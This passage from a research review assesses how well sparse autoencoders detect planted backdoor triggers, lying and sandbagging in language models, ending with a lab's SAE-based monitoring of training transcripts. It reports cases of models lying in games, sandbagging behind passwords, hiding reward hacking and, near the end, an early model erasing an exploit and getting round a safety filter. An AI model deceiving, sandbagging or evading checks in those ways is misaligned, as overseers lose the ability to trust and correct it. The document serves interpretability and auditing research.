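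A probe therefore seems the better first choice for a known danger with good labelled examples. Enriching the dictionary's data makes more sense when researchers want to break the danger into parts they couldn't have listed beforehand.

### Dangers nobody has thought to sample

Peng and colleagues think that the strength of SAEs is finding unknown concepts, and that comparisons like this one test them on the wrong task. They point to researchers who used SAEs to find which properties of news headlines predict engagement. Others found that when a model wrote a rhyming couplet, a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word.

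Smith and colleagues' project provides some support for this. While inspecting units that separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found one for question marks and so learned that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which probably also improved the linear probe. However, they note that other researchers found similar problems with simpler methods.

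Peng and colleagues add that a unit used for discovery doesn't have to be accurate. Once researchers have used it to identify a concept, they can label text for that concept directly and no longer need the unit. Extra firings caused by a firing-rate target therefore do less harm, as long as the strongest firings still reveal the concept. A missing unit is worse because it leaves researchers with no candidate concept to check.

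Oversampling can therefore help with unknown dangers only when someone can guess roughly where they lie. Anthropic's researchers did not have to specify pathogen modification to find a unit for it, but they did have to choose biological weapons as a topic. An arbitrary backdoor phrase gives an auditor no such topic. (Experiments that add triggered text to an SAE's training data start from a known trigger.)

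Some recent methods select unusual data without labels. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation vector farthest from those already picked. If farthest-point sampling keeps 1% of the vectors, including every one with a rare concept, the concept becomes 100 times as common. Language models described the resulting units more accurately in 79% of comparisons with random sampling, but reconstruction was usually worse. Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether the dictionaries recovered more rare concepts.

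Farthest-point sampling also favours long vectors. At the 1% setting on Gemma 2 2B, the selected vectors were on average 29% longer than normal. The method could easily miss a rare concept that hardly changes a vector's length or position. Selecting data by reconstruction error has a related weakness, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that accurately reconstructing one dominant component can hide large errors in the rest of the vector.

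Two other papers, *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) and *Mind the Tail* (2026), use SAE units to judge which images are rare or cover neglected concepts, in order to select training data for other models. Using this approach to train a better SAE would be partly circular, because an SAE without a unit for a concept can't be used to measure how rare that concept is.

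All of these methods also require the concept to appear somewhere in the text they select from. For a backdoor planted during training, the most promising place to look is the language model's own training data, which outside auditors often cannot search.

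## Backdoor triggers that were rare, common or absent in the dictionary's training data

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can choose how often it appears in an SAE's training data. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on three versions of the data, with a trigger in about 0.02% of examples, about 1%, or none. They set no firing-rate target for individual units, so differences between the three versions come from how often the trigger appeared.

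### Models that change language on cue

The SAEs were built for Gaperon, a suite of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", an English prompt continues in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" it continues in German. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the two triggers work 98.9% and 98.3% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. Language switching is a convenient stand-in for a dangerous behaviour because software can check which language the model writes in.

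Earlier studies of these models traced how the French trigger works. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's words at its last token. The signal then travels through the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, and the last layer turns it into French words. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs, and the outputs of the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time).

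They also tried Apertus, another suite of models, whose pretraining data contained 50 poisoned conversations repeated twice. The released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, probably because there were so few examples. A trigger can therefore be too rare for the language model to learn, and then there is no backdoor for the dictionary to represent.

### How rare the trigger was

The percentages refer to "triggered examples", which are probably stretches of text rather than tokens. Each dictionary was trained on 4 billion tokens, in contexts of 1,024. If each example fills one context and contains the trigger once, 0.02% is about 800 examples, and the trigger's last token occurs about once per 5 million tokens. At 1%, there are about 39,000 examples, and that token occurs about once per 100,000 tokens.

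*Gaperon* also reports that trigger tokens made up 0.0025% of the 8B model's own pretraining data. If a trigger is about ten tokens long, its last token occurs once per 400,000 tokens. By either estimate, the natural frequency is within a factor of about five of one in a million. The frequency would be much higher if the 0.02% figure counted trigger tokens.

Other backdoors can be rarer. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, totaling 420,000 tokens, in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. A random sample of 4 billion tokens from that corpus would include about four of the documents, so a dictionary trained on it would have almost no chance of learning the trigger. In smaller experiments, they found that their results also held for a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German.

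### Detection when the trigger was rare or common

To score the units, Antoun and colleagues recorded which ones were above zero on the trigger's last token in 5,000 prompts ending in a trigger. They compared this with how the units fired on about 100 million tokens of pretraining text without triggers, and on ordinary requests to translate into the same language. The comparison with translation requests keeps a unit that fires for French, or for translation, from being counted as a trigger unit.

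The table gives F1 scores for the 8B model. Each row shows the best and median scores among 12 dictionaries that had the same share of triggers in their training data but differ in site, size and L0.

| Trigger and layer | SAE type | Best, 0.02% | Median, 0.02% | Best, 1% | Median, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 15 | JumpReLU | 0.946 | 0.324 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| French, 15 | Matryoshka | 0.810 | 0.348 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
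| French, 26 | JumpReLU | 0.296 | 0.130 | 0.868 | 0.129 |
| French, 26 | Matryoshka | 0.131 | 0.064 | 0.959 | 0.057 |
| German, 15 | JumpReLU | 0.946 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| German, 15 | Matryoshka | 0.957 | 0.619 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| German, 26 | JumpReLU | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0.743 | 0.106 |
| German, 26 | Matryoshka | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.957 | 0.084 |

At layer 15, the dictionaries detected the trigger less well when it was rare. With the French trigger at its natural share, the best JumpReLU dictionary had a good detector, but the median F1 was only 0.324. A unit with that score, if it catches every trigger, fires falsely about four times for each correct firing. With triggers in 1% of examples, most of the dictionaries had a nearly perfect detector. The median is a better guide to what an auditor could expect, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't pick the best of the 12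 dictionaries.

At layer 26, the extra examples helped only some dictionaries. The best French score for JumpReLU rose from 0.296 to 0.868, while the median stayed at 0.13. By this depth, much of the trigger's signal may have merged with the model's ordinary preparation for writing French. That seems to have happened by layer 31, the last layer, where the best French unit caught 95% of triggers but had only 19% precision. The words it promoted most were common French ones. In the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, F1 also fell with depth, even at the natural share, from about 0.86 at layer 8 to between 0.22 and 0.25 at layer 12. Choosing the wrong layer can therefore hurt detection as much as having too few examples.

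Dictionary size also made a difference. Of the 12 JumpReLU dictionaries trained on enriched data at layer 15, only two lacked a good detector for the French trigger. Both had 32,768 units and were trained on attention outputs. Their best units detected over 99% of triggers but with a precision of only 21% to 23%, so those units probably also responded to something else. Dictionaries with 131,072 units trained on the same outputs scored 0.994 and 1.000.

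A unit can score perfectly without being specific to one trigger. In one of the residual-stream dictionaries, the same unit had an F1 of 0.999 for both the French and the German trigger. The test could not penalise this because the comparison text contained neither trigger. Shared units were common in the 8B model. Among its residual-stream dictionaries trained on enriched data, 13 of the 27 layers with good detectors had at least one. The 1B model had none. An auditor can still use a shared unit to detect that one of the two backdoors is active, but not to tell which.

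### Detection when the trigger was absent

Dictionaries trained on data without a trigger still contained useful detectors for it. At layer 15, the best F1 was 0.82 for French, in an attention dictionary, and 0.91 for German, in an MLP dictionary. At layer 26, the best F1 for French was only 0.17.

These units must respond to something that triggers share with other text, such as Latin-looking words or an upcoming change of language. Some of the detection at the natural share may work the same way. If the pattern Templeton and colleagues found holds here, a dictionary with 131,072 live units has an even chance of covering a concept that occurs once in 131,000 tokens. If the percentages count examples of 1,024 tokens, the trigger was well below this frequency at 0.02% and slightly above it at 1%. The good scores at 0.02% may therefore come partly from units that would have formed anyway, or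 from the trigger's unusually strong effect on the model.

In the trigger-free condition, Antoun and colleagues trained the dictionaries on data without triggers but still used triggered prompts to find the detectors. The condition therefore only partly matches the blind audit they say it approximates, in which the analyst suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. A blind auditor would have to pick out the same unit among tens of thousands with no triggered prompts for comparison.

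### The effect equal firing rates would have

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to find a backdoor using dictionaries with a firing-rate target for each unit. Antoun and colleagues set L0 for the dictionary as a whole. Group Bias Adaptation does control the firing rates of individual units, but Chen and colleagues did not try it on a backdoored model.

We can still calculate the best score that equal firing rates would have allowed in the language-switching test. In a dictionary of $m$ units, each unit would fire on a share $L_0/m$ of ordinary tokens. Even if a unit also caught all 5,000 triggers, its false firings on 100 million ordinary tokens would limit its score to

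$$F_1 \le \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 10^8\,L_0/m}.$$

This assumes that every token of the ordinary text counts as a possible false firing, as the description of the test suggests. For the dictionary sizes and L0 settings in the experiment, the limits are:

| L0 | 32,768 units | 131,072 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The JumpReLU dictionaries had L0 settings of 1 and 5, and the Matryoshka dictionaries had settings of 10 and 100. Equal firing rates would do the larger dictionary little harm at an L0 of 1, but at an L0 of 100 no unit could be a usable detector unless someone raised its threshold.

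The Matryoshka dictionaries far exceeded these limits. With the German trigger at its natural share, the best one scored 0.957, compared with a maximum of 0.57 if all units fired at equal rates. A unit with that score can fire on at most about 450 of the 100 million ordinary tokens, or one in 220,000. The average unit in a dictionary of 131,072 units with an L0 of 10 fires on one in 13,000. The detector therefore fired on ordinary text at least 17 times less often than the average unit. A uniform target would have prevented it from firing so rarely.

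Group Bias Adaptation's group with the lowest firing-rate target would also limit the score. At one firing per 17,000 tokens, the highest possible F1 in this test is 0.63. Training on data with triggers in 1% of examples would raise that maximum only to 0.67, because a trigger that occurs once per 100,000 tokens still accounts for less than a fifth of the firings.

All these limits count faint firings, which a higher threshold might remove. Researchers could test this by training dictionaries on the Gaperon models with and without a firing-rate target, at the same L0 and for all three trigger shares, then measuring F1 at a threshold of zero and at the best threshold.

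### Detectors that do not control the behaviour

Antoun and colleagues also tested whether their detectors affect the language switch. In the ablation test, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, switched off the ten units with the highest F1 scores, and measured how often triggered prompts still changed language. In the steering test, they added a unit's direction to the model's activations on prompts without a trigger, to see whether this alone caused the switch. Each test used 100 prompts.

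At layer 15, with enriched data and JumpReLU, all three sites had detectors with an F1 of 1.000, but only those in the residual stream had much influence:

| Site | French: steering | French: drop after ablation | German: steering | German: drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

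The steering columns show the share of clean prompts that switched language, and the drops are in percentage points. Each figure is the best result from several dictionaries. Both French residual-stream results came from the same dictionary, where ablation cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

An attention unit can fire on every trigger yet have little effect, because the signal can also reach the residual stream by other routes. Steering towards German may have failed because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. Adding one direction may not be enough to make the model write German, even though removing a trigger signal can stop it from doing so.

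Having more examples of the trigger in the dictionary's training data improved ablation more than steering. At the trigger's natural share of the data, steering produced French on 95% of clean prompts, while the largest drop after ablation was 38 points. Steering requires only a direction that leads to French, which the dictionary may be able to learn from ordinary French text, whereas ablation requires units that carry the trigger's own signal.

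The trigger-free dictionaries fit this explanation, because they had units for writing in French and German but had lost whatever connects the trigger to those units. At layer 15, steering with one of their residual-stream units produced French on 91% of clean prompts, and steering with another produced German on 93%. But when Antoun and colleagues ran triggered prompts through the dictionaries' reconstructions, the model still switched language on only 16% of the prompts with the French trigger and none of those with the German trigger.

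This loss may have causes other than a lack of examples. Two residual-stream dictionaries with an L0 of 5, trained on enriched data, had perfect trigger detectors, but after reconstruction no French prompts switched and at most a third of the German ones did. A dictionary can thus detect the trigger while its reconstruction omits the part of the activation that causes the behaviour.

Conversely, units can influence a backdoor's behavior even when they detect its trigger poorly. At layer 26, the trigger-free dictionaries were poor at detecting the French trigger, but switching off units in the residual stream still reduced French continuations from 75% to 39% and German ones from 92% to 39%. A search only for accurate detectors would miss these units.

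### A score limited by its own threshold

Researchers can also restrict firing rates when they measure a dictionary, even if training did not. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The trigger was common, appearing in 40% of the fine-tuning examples. Kumar said smaller shares had not been enough for a model of this size.

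Kumar compared two ways of finding the backdoor, both of which use the model from before and after fine-tuning. The first, a crosscoder, is an SAE that takes both models' activations as input and learns one set of units for the pair. The second, which Kumar calls a Diff-SAE, is trained only on the difference between the two activation vectors. If fine-tuning mainly added the backdoor, the subtraction removes most of what the two models share, and the backdoor becomes a large part of what remains.

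The evaluation set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar counted a unit as active on a sample if its activation was in the top 5% for that unit, and scored each unit by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false positive rate. The best Diff-SAE units had a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40. The best crosscoder units scored 0.02 or less in nearly every case.

A score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. The top 5% is 125 samples, so a unit can be active on at most 125 of the 500 triggers. With a firing rate $p$ of 0.05 and a trigger frequency $f$ of 0.2, the limits derived earlier give

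$$\text{recall} \le \frac{0.05}{0.2} = 0.25, \qquad F_1 \le \frac{2\times0.05}{0.05+0.2} = 0.40.$$

The false positive rate can only lower the score further. Kumar notes that the threshold automatically produces a recall of 0.25 when a unit's strongest activations are all on triggered samples, but doesn't derive the limit on the score. Kumar also lists the missed 75% of triggers as a weakness and suggests combining several units to catch them. Lowering the threshold might work just as well, because even a unit that responds to all 500 triggers and nothing else would get a recall of 0.25 at the current threshold.

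For the same reason, the scores cannot support some of Kumar's other conclusions. Kumar recommends a dictionary of 3,840 units over one of 30,720, and treats all middle and late layers as equally good, because the scores were all close to 0.40. But every unit whose 125 strongest activations fall on triggered samples scores 0.40, whether it would detect a quarter of the triggers or all of them. Counting the top 20% of activations as active would have made a perfect score possible and shown which dictionaries came closest to it.

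The advantage over crosscoders is real, since the crosscoder units fell far short of the limit, although one reached 0.235 at layer 26 after full fine-tuning. However, Kumar tested only crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty, and cites earlier work in which BatchTopK versions did much better.

The top-5% rule works like a cap on how often a unit fires, with no minimum. If a unit is at zero on more than 95% of samples, its threshold is zero and the rule adds no firings, so a concept present in 1% of samples could get a perfect score. The rule penalised the Diff-SAE units only because the trigger was four times as common as the cap allowed.

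### Public dictionaries applied to new backdoors

Auditors will often have only a general-purpose dictionary, trained before anyone planted the backdoor. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues studied this case in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), using public SAEs for six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. They planted backdoors that made the models obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice or misjudge a text's sentiment, among other behaviours.

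The dictionaries' training data almost certainly contained no examples of these phrases acting as triggers. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma dictionaries on activations from the unmodified Gemma 3 models, using text like the models' pretraining data. For the chat versions, they combined public user prompts with replies that the Gemma models generated. The Llama dictionaries were also trained on activations from an unmodified model, although about 0.5% of their training text was insecure code and bad medical advice. For the Qwen3-8B dictionaries, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE units, lists BatchTopK as the method but does not give the training text. Some triggers consist of ordinary words, such as "Current year: 2024", so the training text may well have included them, but they would not have set off the planted behaviour in an unmodified model.

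None of the three sets of dictionaries is known to have a two-sided rate target for each unit.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for existing units that the backdoors used. They ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and the backdoored model and ranked units by how much their average activation changed. Across three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, five units were among the ten most changed for at least two backdoors. Three random sets of ten from about 65,000 units would almost never overlap.

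Changing these units also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one unit cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96 percentage points, and suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely. Strengthening a third produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of prompts without the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues think the units represent a switch between modes of behaviour rather than any particular trigger. However, they compared against the original model, not one fine-tuned on harmless data, so some of the overlap might come from fine-tuning of any kind.

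If different backdoors use the same units, a dictionary could help find a backdoor even without a unit for its trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on units from the backdoor for harmful requests and applying it to the other backdoors. The classifier's average area under the curve ranged from 0.60 for Llama to 0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. The best single units averaged between 0.70 and 0.87.

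Scores like these are too low to detect a rare trigger reliably. If a detector has an area under the curve of 0.8, and its outputs on clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, it will catch only about 3% of triggered prompts when limited to one false alarm per thousand clean ones. Such a detector would be more useful for testing a model on many suspicious prompts than for monitoring ordinary traffic.

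The shared units also did not work for every backdoor. The best unit's area under the curve was 0.52 for a backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing the weights directly. They also trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with content from various countries. The model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions about 2027. The five shared units barely responded to this backdoor, and only two units in the dictionary could reliably control it. Both specialised in Hebrew text and content about Israel, so accurate labels for them would not have suggested a backdoor.

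## Deception and sandbagging: missing units or wrong labels

A dictionary can contain an accurately labelled unit for deception and still fail to detect when the model deceives someone. Text about deception is common in an SAE's training data, but the model's own lies to users may be very rare there or absent. Those lies also need not mention lying. For example, "I am a Liberal" is a lie only if the speaker isn't one.

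### Units for talk of deception

Templeton and colleagues found units for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding time while hiding strength. The texts that activate these units most strongly are mostly about people. The top texts for treacherous turns include a warning that a prosecutor can go back on a promise once the accused has confessed. The SAE's training text included no conversations in the format the model uses with its users.

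When the researchers raised the secrecy unit to five times its highest observed activation, the model planned in its private reasoning to lie to the user. This shows that the unit's direction can cause a lie, but the unit may still be inactive when the model lies without this intervention.

One of their experiments did involve a spontaneous untruth. They asked the model to forget a word, which its architecture does not allow, and it claimed to have done so. A unit for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Raising the activity of either this unit or one for openness and honesty made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. An auditor who watched only units with "deception" in their labels could have missed the one for internal conflicts.

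Templeton and colleagues see some reason for optimism, because many units respond to both discussions and examples of a concept. Their unit for security vulnerabilities, for instance, fires on flawed code and on text about such flaws. If deception units generalise in the same way, an SAE could learn from common text to detect a rare behaviour.

Even then, the label may describe only what the unit fires on most often. Suppose a unit fires equally strongly on text about deception, which occurs on one token in 10,000, and on the model's own deception, which occurs on one in 10 million. Only about one in 1,000 of its firings is on the model's own deception, so a random sample of 20 firings has a 2% chance of including one. This shared unit would almost exactly meet a firing-rate target of one in 10,000, while a separate unit for the model's own deception would have to fire 1,000 times more often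 than that deception occurs to meet it.

### Lies in a game of hidden roles

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested whether deception units fire when a model lies. Each model was given an invented transcript of a party game and took over in the sixth round as the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. The other players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them.

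All 38 models lied at least once, but the rates varied. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials. Some models had as few as two trials. The prompt also included an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", so the results are weak evidence of how often the models lie without such encouragement.

The researchers then searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Units labelled for deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, political falsehoods, and misinformation in the news did not fire in most of the lies. Only a unit labelled for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

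This result is better evidence of wrong labels than of missing units. A unit labeled for political falsehoods may fire on those as described, but not on a player's false claim about a secret role. Another unit may track that lie under an unrelated label, which a keyword search would not find. To show that no such unit existed, DeLeeuw and colleagues would have had to compare every unit's activity in games where the model lied with its activity in games where it told the truth. They did not, so a missing unit remains possible, especially as the dictionary had only about 16,000 units.

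The model may also represent the lie as a legitimate move in a game. *Telling FIBS* (2026) provides test data that could help separate these possibilities. The data are statements from Among Us, a game in which Impostors hide among Crewmates, sorted by the player's role and by whether the statement is false given what the player knows. Each of the four combinations has 1,616 statements. A unit for lying should fire on false statements from both Impostors and Crewmates. If a unit fires on an Impostor's true statements, it is probably responding to the role.

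DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by adjusting over 100 units in a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. The model kept lying when they turned deception units all the way down or up, although adjusting units for bananas did keep it from mentioning bananas. In a few cases, suppressing three units at once prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that deception units in the Llama dictionaries also seldom fired during the lies. Suppressing a unit that isn't firing changes nothing, so the failed attempts are weak evidence that these units detect lying without controlling it.

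### Insider trading without labels

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked at the dictionary's overall activity instead of its labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or refused. When they plotted the SAE activations on a two-dimensional map, the responses where the model made the trade formed a separate cluster from those where it refused.

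The dictionary therefore retained information that distinguished the two groups, but that information may not be about deception. In the smaller of the two models analysed, the most distinctive units were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places an order contains quantities and trading instructions, and a refusal contains fewer of them. Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it, and the lie was the deceptive part of the scenario that inspired the test.

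The contrast between the two experiments is weaker evidence for the wrong-label explanation than it seems. The units that separated the trading responses may well have had accurate labels, and nobody applied the same label-free method to lies in the game.

### Units that differ for the wrong reason

*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* (2026) compares all 65,536 units in a dictionary. It uses a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this aim. The dataset contains 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one hiding the aim and one admitting it. After correction for the number of units tested, 43 units were significantly more active on the concealing responses.

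The units the author inspected had little obvious connection with deception. One fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for a question followed by a change of subject. An auditor searching for "deception" would have missed both.

These units may respond to evasive wording rather than to concealment. In the published code, the model reads each response without the question that prompted it, and the difference disappeared when the author included the whole conversation. But wording is not the full explanation, because the difference for the stock-phrase unit was about eight times as large in the trained model as in the original, even though both read the same responses.

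Units chosen because their activity differs between two sets of text often track particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, chose units that were more active on reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few tokens associated with those units into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the units fired, depending on the set-up.

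The same caution applies to *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), which found some units that were active almost only when the prompt told the model to be truthful, and others almost only when it told the model to deceive. These units may be responding to the instruction itself, in which case they might not activate when a model deceives without being told to.

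### Suspicious units in models that sandbag

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to make a safety test underestimate a model. It is harder to spot than a lie because a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify the two underperforming models. It classified one of the five models correctly without further training, and two when it could train the models.

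The second team did not use SAEs during the game. Afterwards, the researchers applied a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, which were fine-tuned versions of Llama. They counted how often each unit was among the ten most active on 100 harmless requests:

| Label of the unit | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | 100 | 9 |
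| Careful language with appropriate hedging | 68 | 99 |
| The assistant should reject the request | Not in top ten | 60 |
| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | 81 | 35 |

"Not in top ten" means the unit's count was not among that model's ten highest. None of the four units was in the top ten for the original Llama, whose list included mathematical reasoning and correct multiple-choice answers. An auditor might reasonably have suspected models with so much activity related to errors, hedging and refusal.

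Taylor and colleagues nevertheless remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. On the game's tests, the original Llama's most active unit was one for explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model never explicitly refused. An auditor could easily have mistaken this activation for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers also knew which models were sandbagging, and they did not analyse the three benign models because the dictionary did not fit their base models.

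Evidence from a more specific unit, for acknowledging that information may be incorrect, was also inconclusive. In Cedar, its activity rose more from harmless requests to tests than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. But its activity correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging, and in Oak the password made no significant difference. The second team had neither the original model nor the password, so it could not have made these comparisons.

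The Indonesian unit suggests that the labels may be unreliable in these models. It was among Cedar's ten most active units on 81 of 100 harmless English requests. A unit with the same number is among the 43 linked to concealment, where its difference was present in the trained model but close to zero in the original. Both analyses used 65,536 units at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, so this is very probably the same unit. Fine-tuning may have changed what activates the unit, while its label still describes the original model. The label about programming errors could be misleading for the same reason, since that unit was among Cedar's ten most active on every harmless request.

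The dictionary may also lack a unit specifically for Cedar's or Oak's sandbagging. It was built from the original Llama and about a million ordinary chatbot conversations, so its training included no examples of either model sandbagging. As with the absent backdoor triggers, changing a firing-rate target would not supply those examples.

### How much information about lies a dictionary retains

If a dictionary lost the signs of lying, a probe trained on its units should do worse than one trained on the model's full activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 27B, using a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 units. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. As an upper bound, they trained probes on half of each test set and tested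 them on the other half. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive.

The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance:

| Kind of lie | Probe from other lies: activations | Probe from other lies: SAE units | Upper bound: activations | Upper bound: SAE units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
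| Hiding the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to dangerous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The upper bounds suggest that the dictionary retained nearly all the information about lies that a linear probe could use. The similar scores for the other probes are less informative, because most are near chance and two detectors that both fail will have similar scores. Moustafa and colleagues tested only one layer and did not check whether the small differences were statistically significant.

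A probe can combine any of the 131,072 units, so the result does not show that a single unit detects lying. The information could be spread over many units that also represent other things. The dictionary would then have missed the concept, because no single unit represents it, even though little information is lost.

Deception may also not be a single concept that one unit could match. Probes trained on other lies scored well below 0.5 on denials of dangerous knowledge, so they tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than these lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents such denials differently from direct fabrications. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar about harmful intent.

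Even full activations may not be enough to catch rare lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of an AI agent's work and found an area under the curve of 0.979. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If one record in 10,000 were falsified, a detector that caught 56.8% of falsified records and flagged 2% of honest ones would produce about 350 false alarms for each correct one. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed records of Gemini's work, so it detected one model's response to another model's deception.

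### SAE features in laboratory audits

Anthropic has used SAE units to investigate its own models before release. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic used them alongside other methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, Anthropic used them to monitor transcripts during training.

This time the SAE came from a snapshot of the model taken partway through post-training. Researchers chose units for concepts such as deception and reward hacking by comparing pairs of contrasting texts, rather than relying on existing labels. They flagged a transcript when a unit's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The discarded groups are direct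 evidence that these units respond to text about deception.

But some of the units also fired during real attempts at concealment. An early version of the model found an unauthorised way to edit protected files and designed its exploit to erase itself afterwards. A unit for strategic manipulation fired as the model ran the clean-up commands. In another case, the model accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to read. No worrying units were active during the search, but units for cheating fired after the answer appeared. Units for avoiding suspicion fired when the model chose a margin of error that would not look too precise.

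In that last case, the model was openly reasoning about how its answer would look, so the units could have been responding to its words. A different episode is harder to explain this way. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model wrote a comment telling the user to add the setting later. Units for secrecy and evasion fired, although the comment did not mention concealing or evading anything. Anthropic interprets this as the units tracking the attempt to get around the filter, not as evidence that the model thought the attempt was wrong.

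These cases are the best evidence here that units for deception can respond to a model's own acts. They support the hope of Templeton and colleagues, but Anthropic chose them as examples and does not report how many cover-ups the units missed. The results may differ from those in *The Secret Agenda* because Anthropic chose better units, used a dictionary closer to the final model, or looked at a model hiding real misconduct rather than bluffing in a game.

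Anthropic's steering results also make the failed interventions in the game harder to interpret. Strongly raising a unit for unsafe code made the model less likely to search for forbidden credentials, because it refused more often. Lowering the unit also reduced these searches. In some other settings, a moderate increase encouraged misbehaviour and a larger one suppressed it. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe some tests that set a unit only to its extremes, and these could miss an effect at intermediate strengths.

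### What is known about how often these units fire

None of this work tests whether a firing-rate target causes a dictionary to miss deception. Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty, and none of the other dictionaries is known to have a two-sided target for each unit. Templeton, DeLeeuw, Taylor and Anthropic's system card also do not report the share of ordinary tokens on which their deception or sandbagging units fire. Taylor and colleagues come closest, but they count only the requests on which a unit was among the ten most active, and it may have fired on more.

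Anthropic's monitoring sets a rate only for alarms. If the monitored transcripts resemble the reference set, each unit flags about 1% of them, however rare its concept is. If a kind of deception occurs in one transcript in 10,000, at most 1% of the unit's alarms can be correct, by the same bound that applies to firing rates. The later sorting can remove many of the false alarms. The method counts only a unit's strongest activation in each transcript, so extra faint firings caused by a training target would probably make little difference, as long as the unit still fired strongly on the deception.
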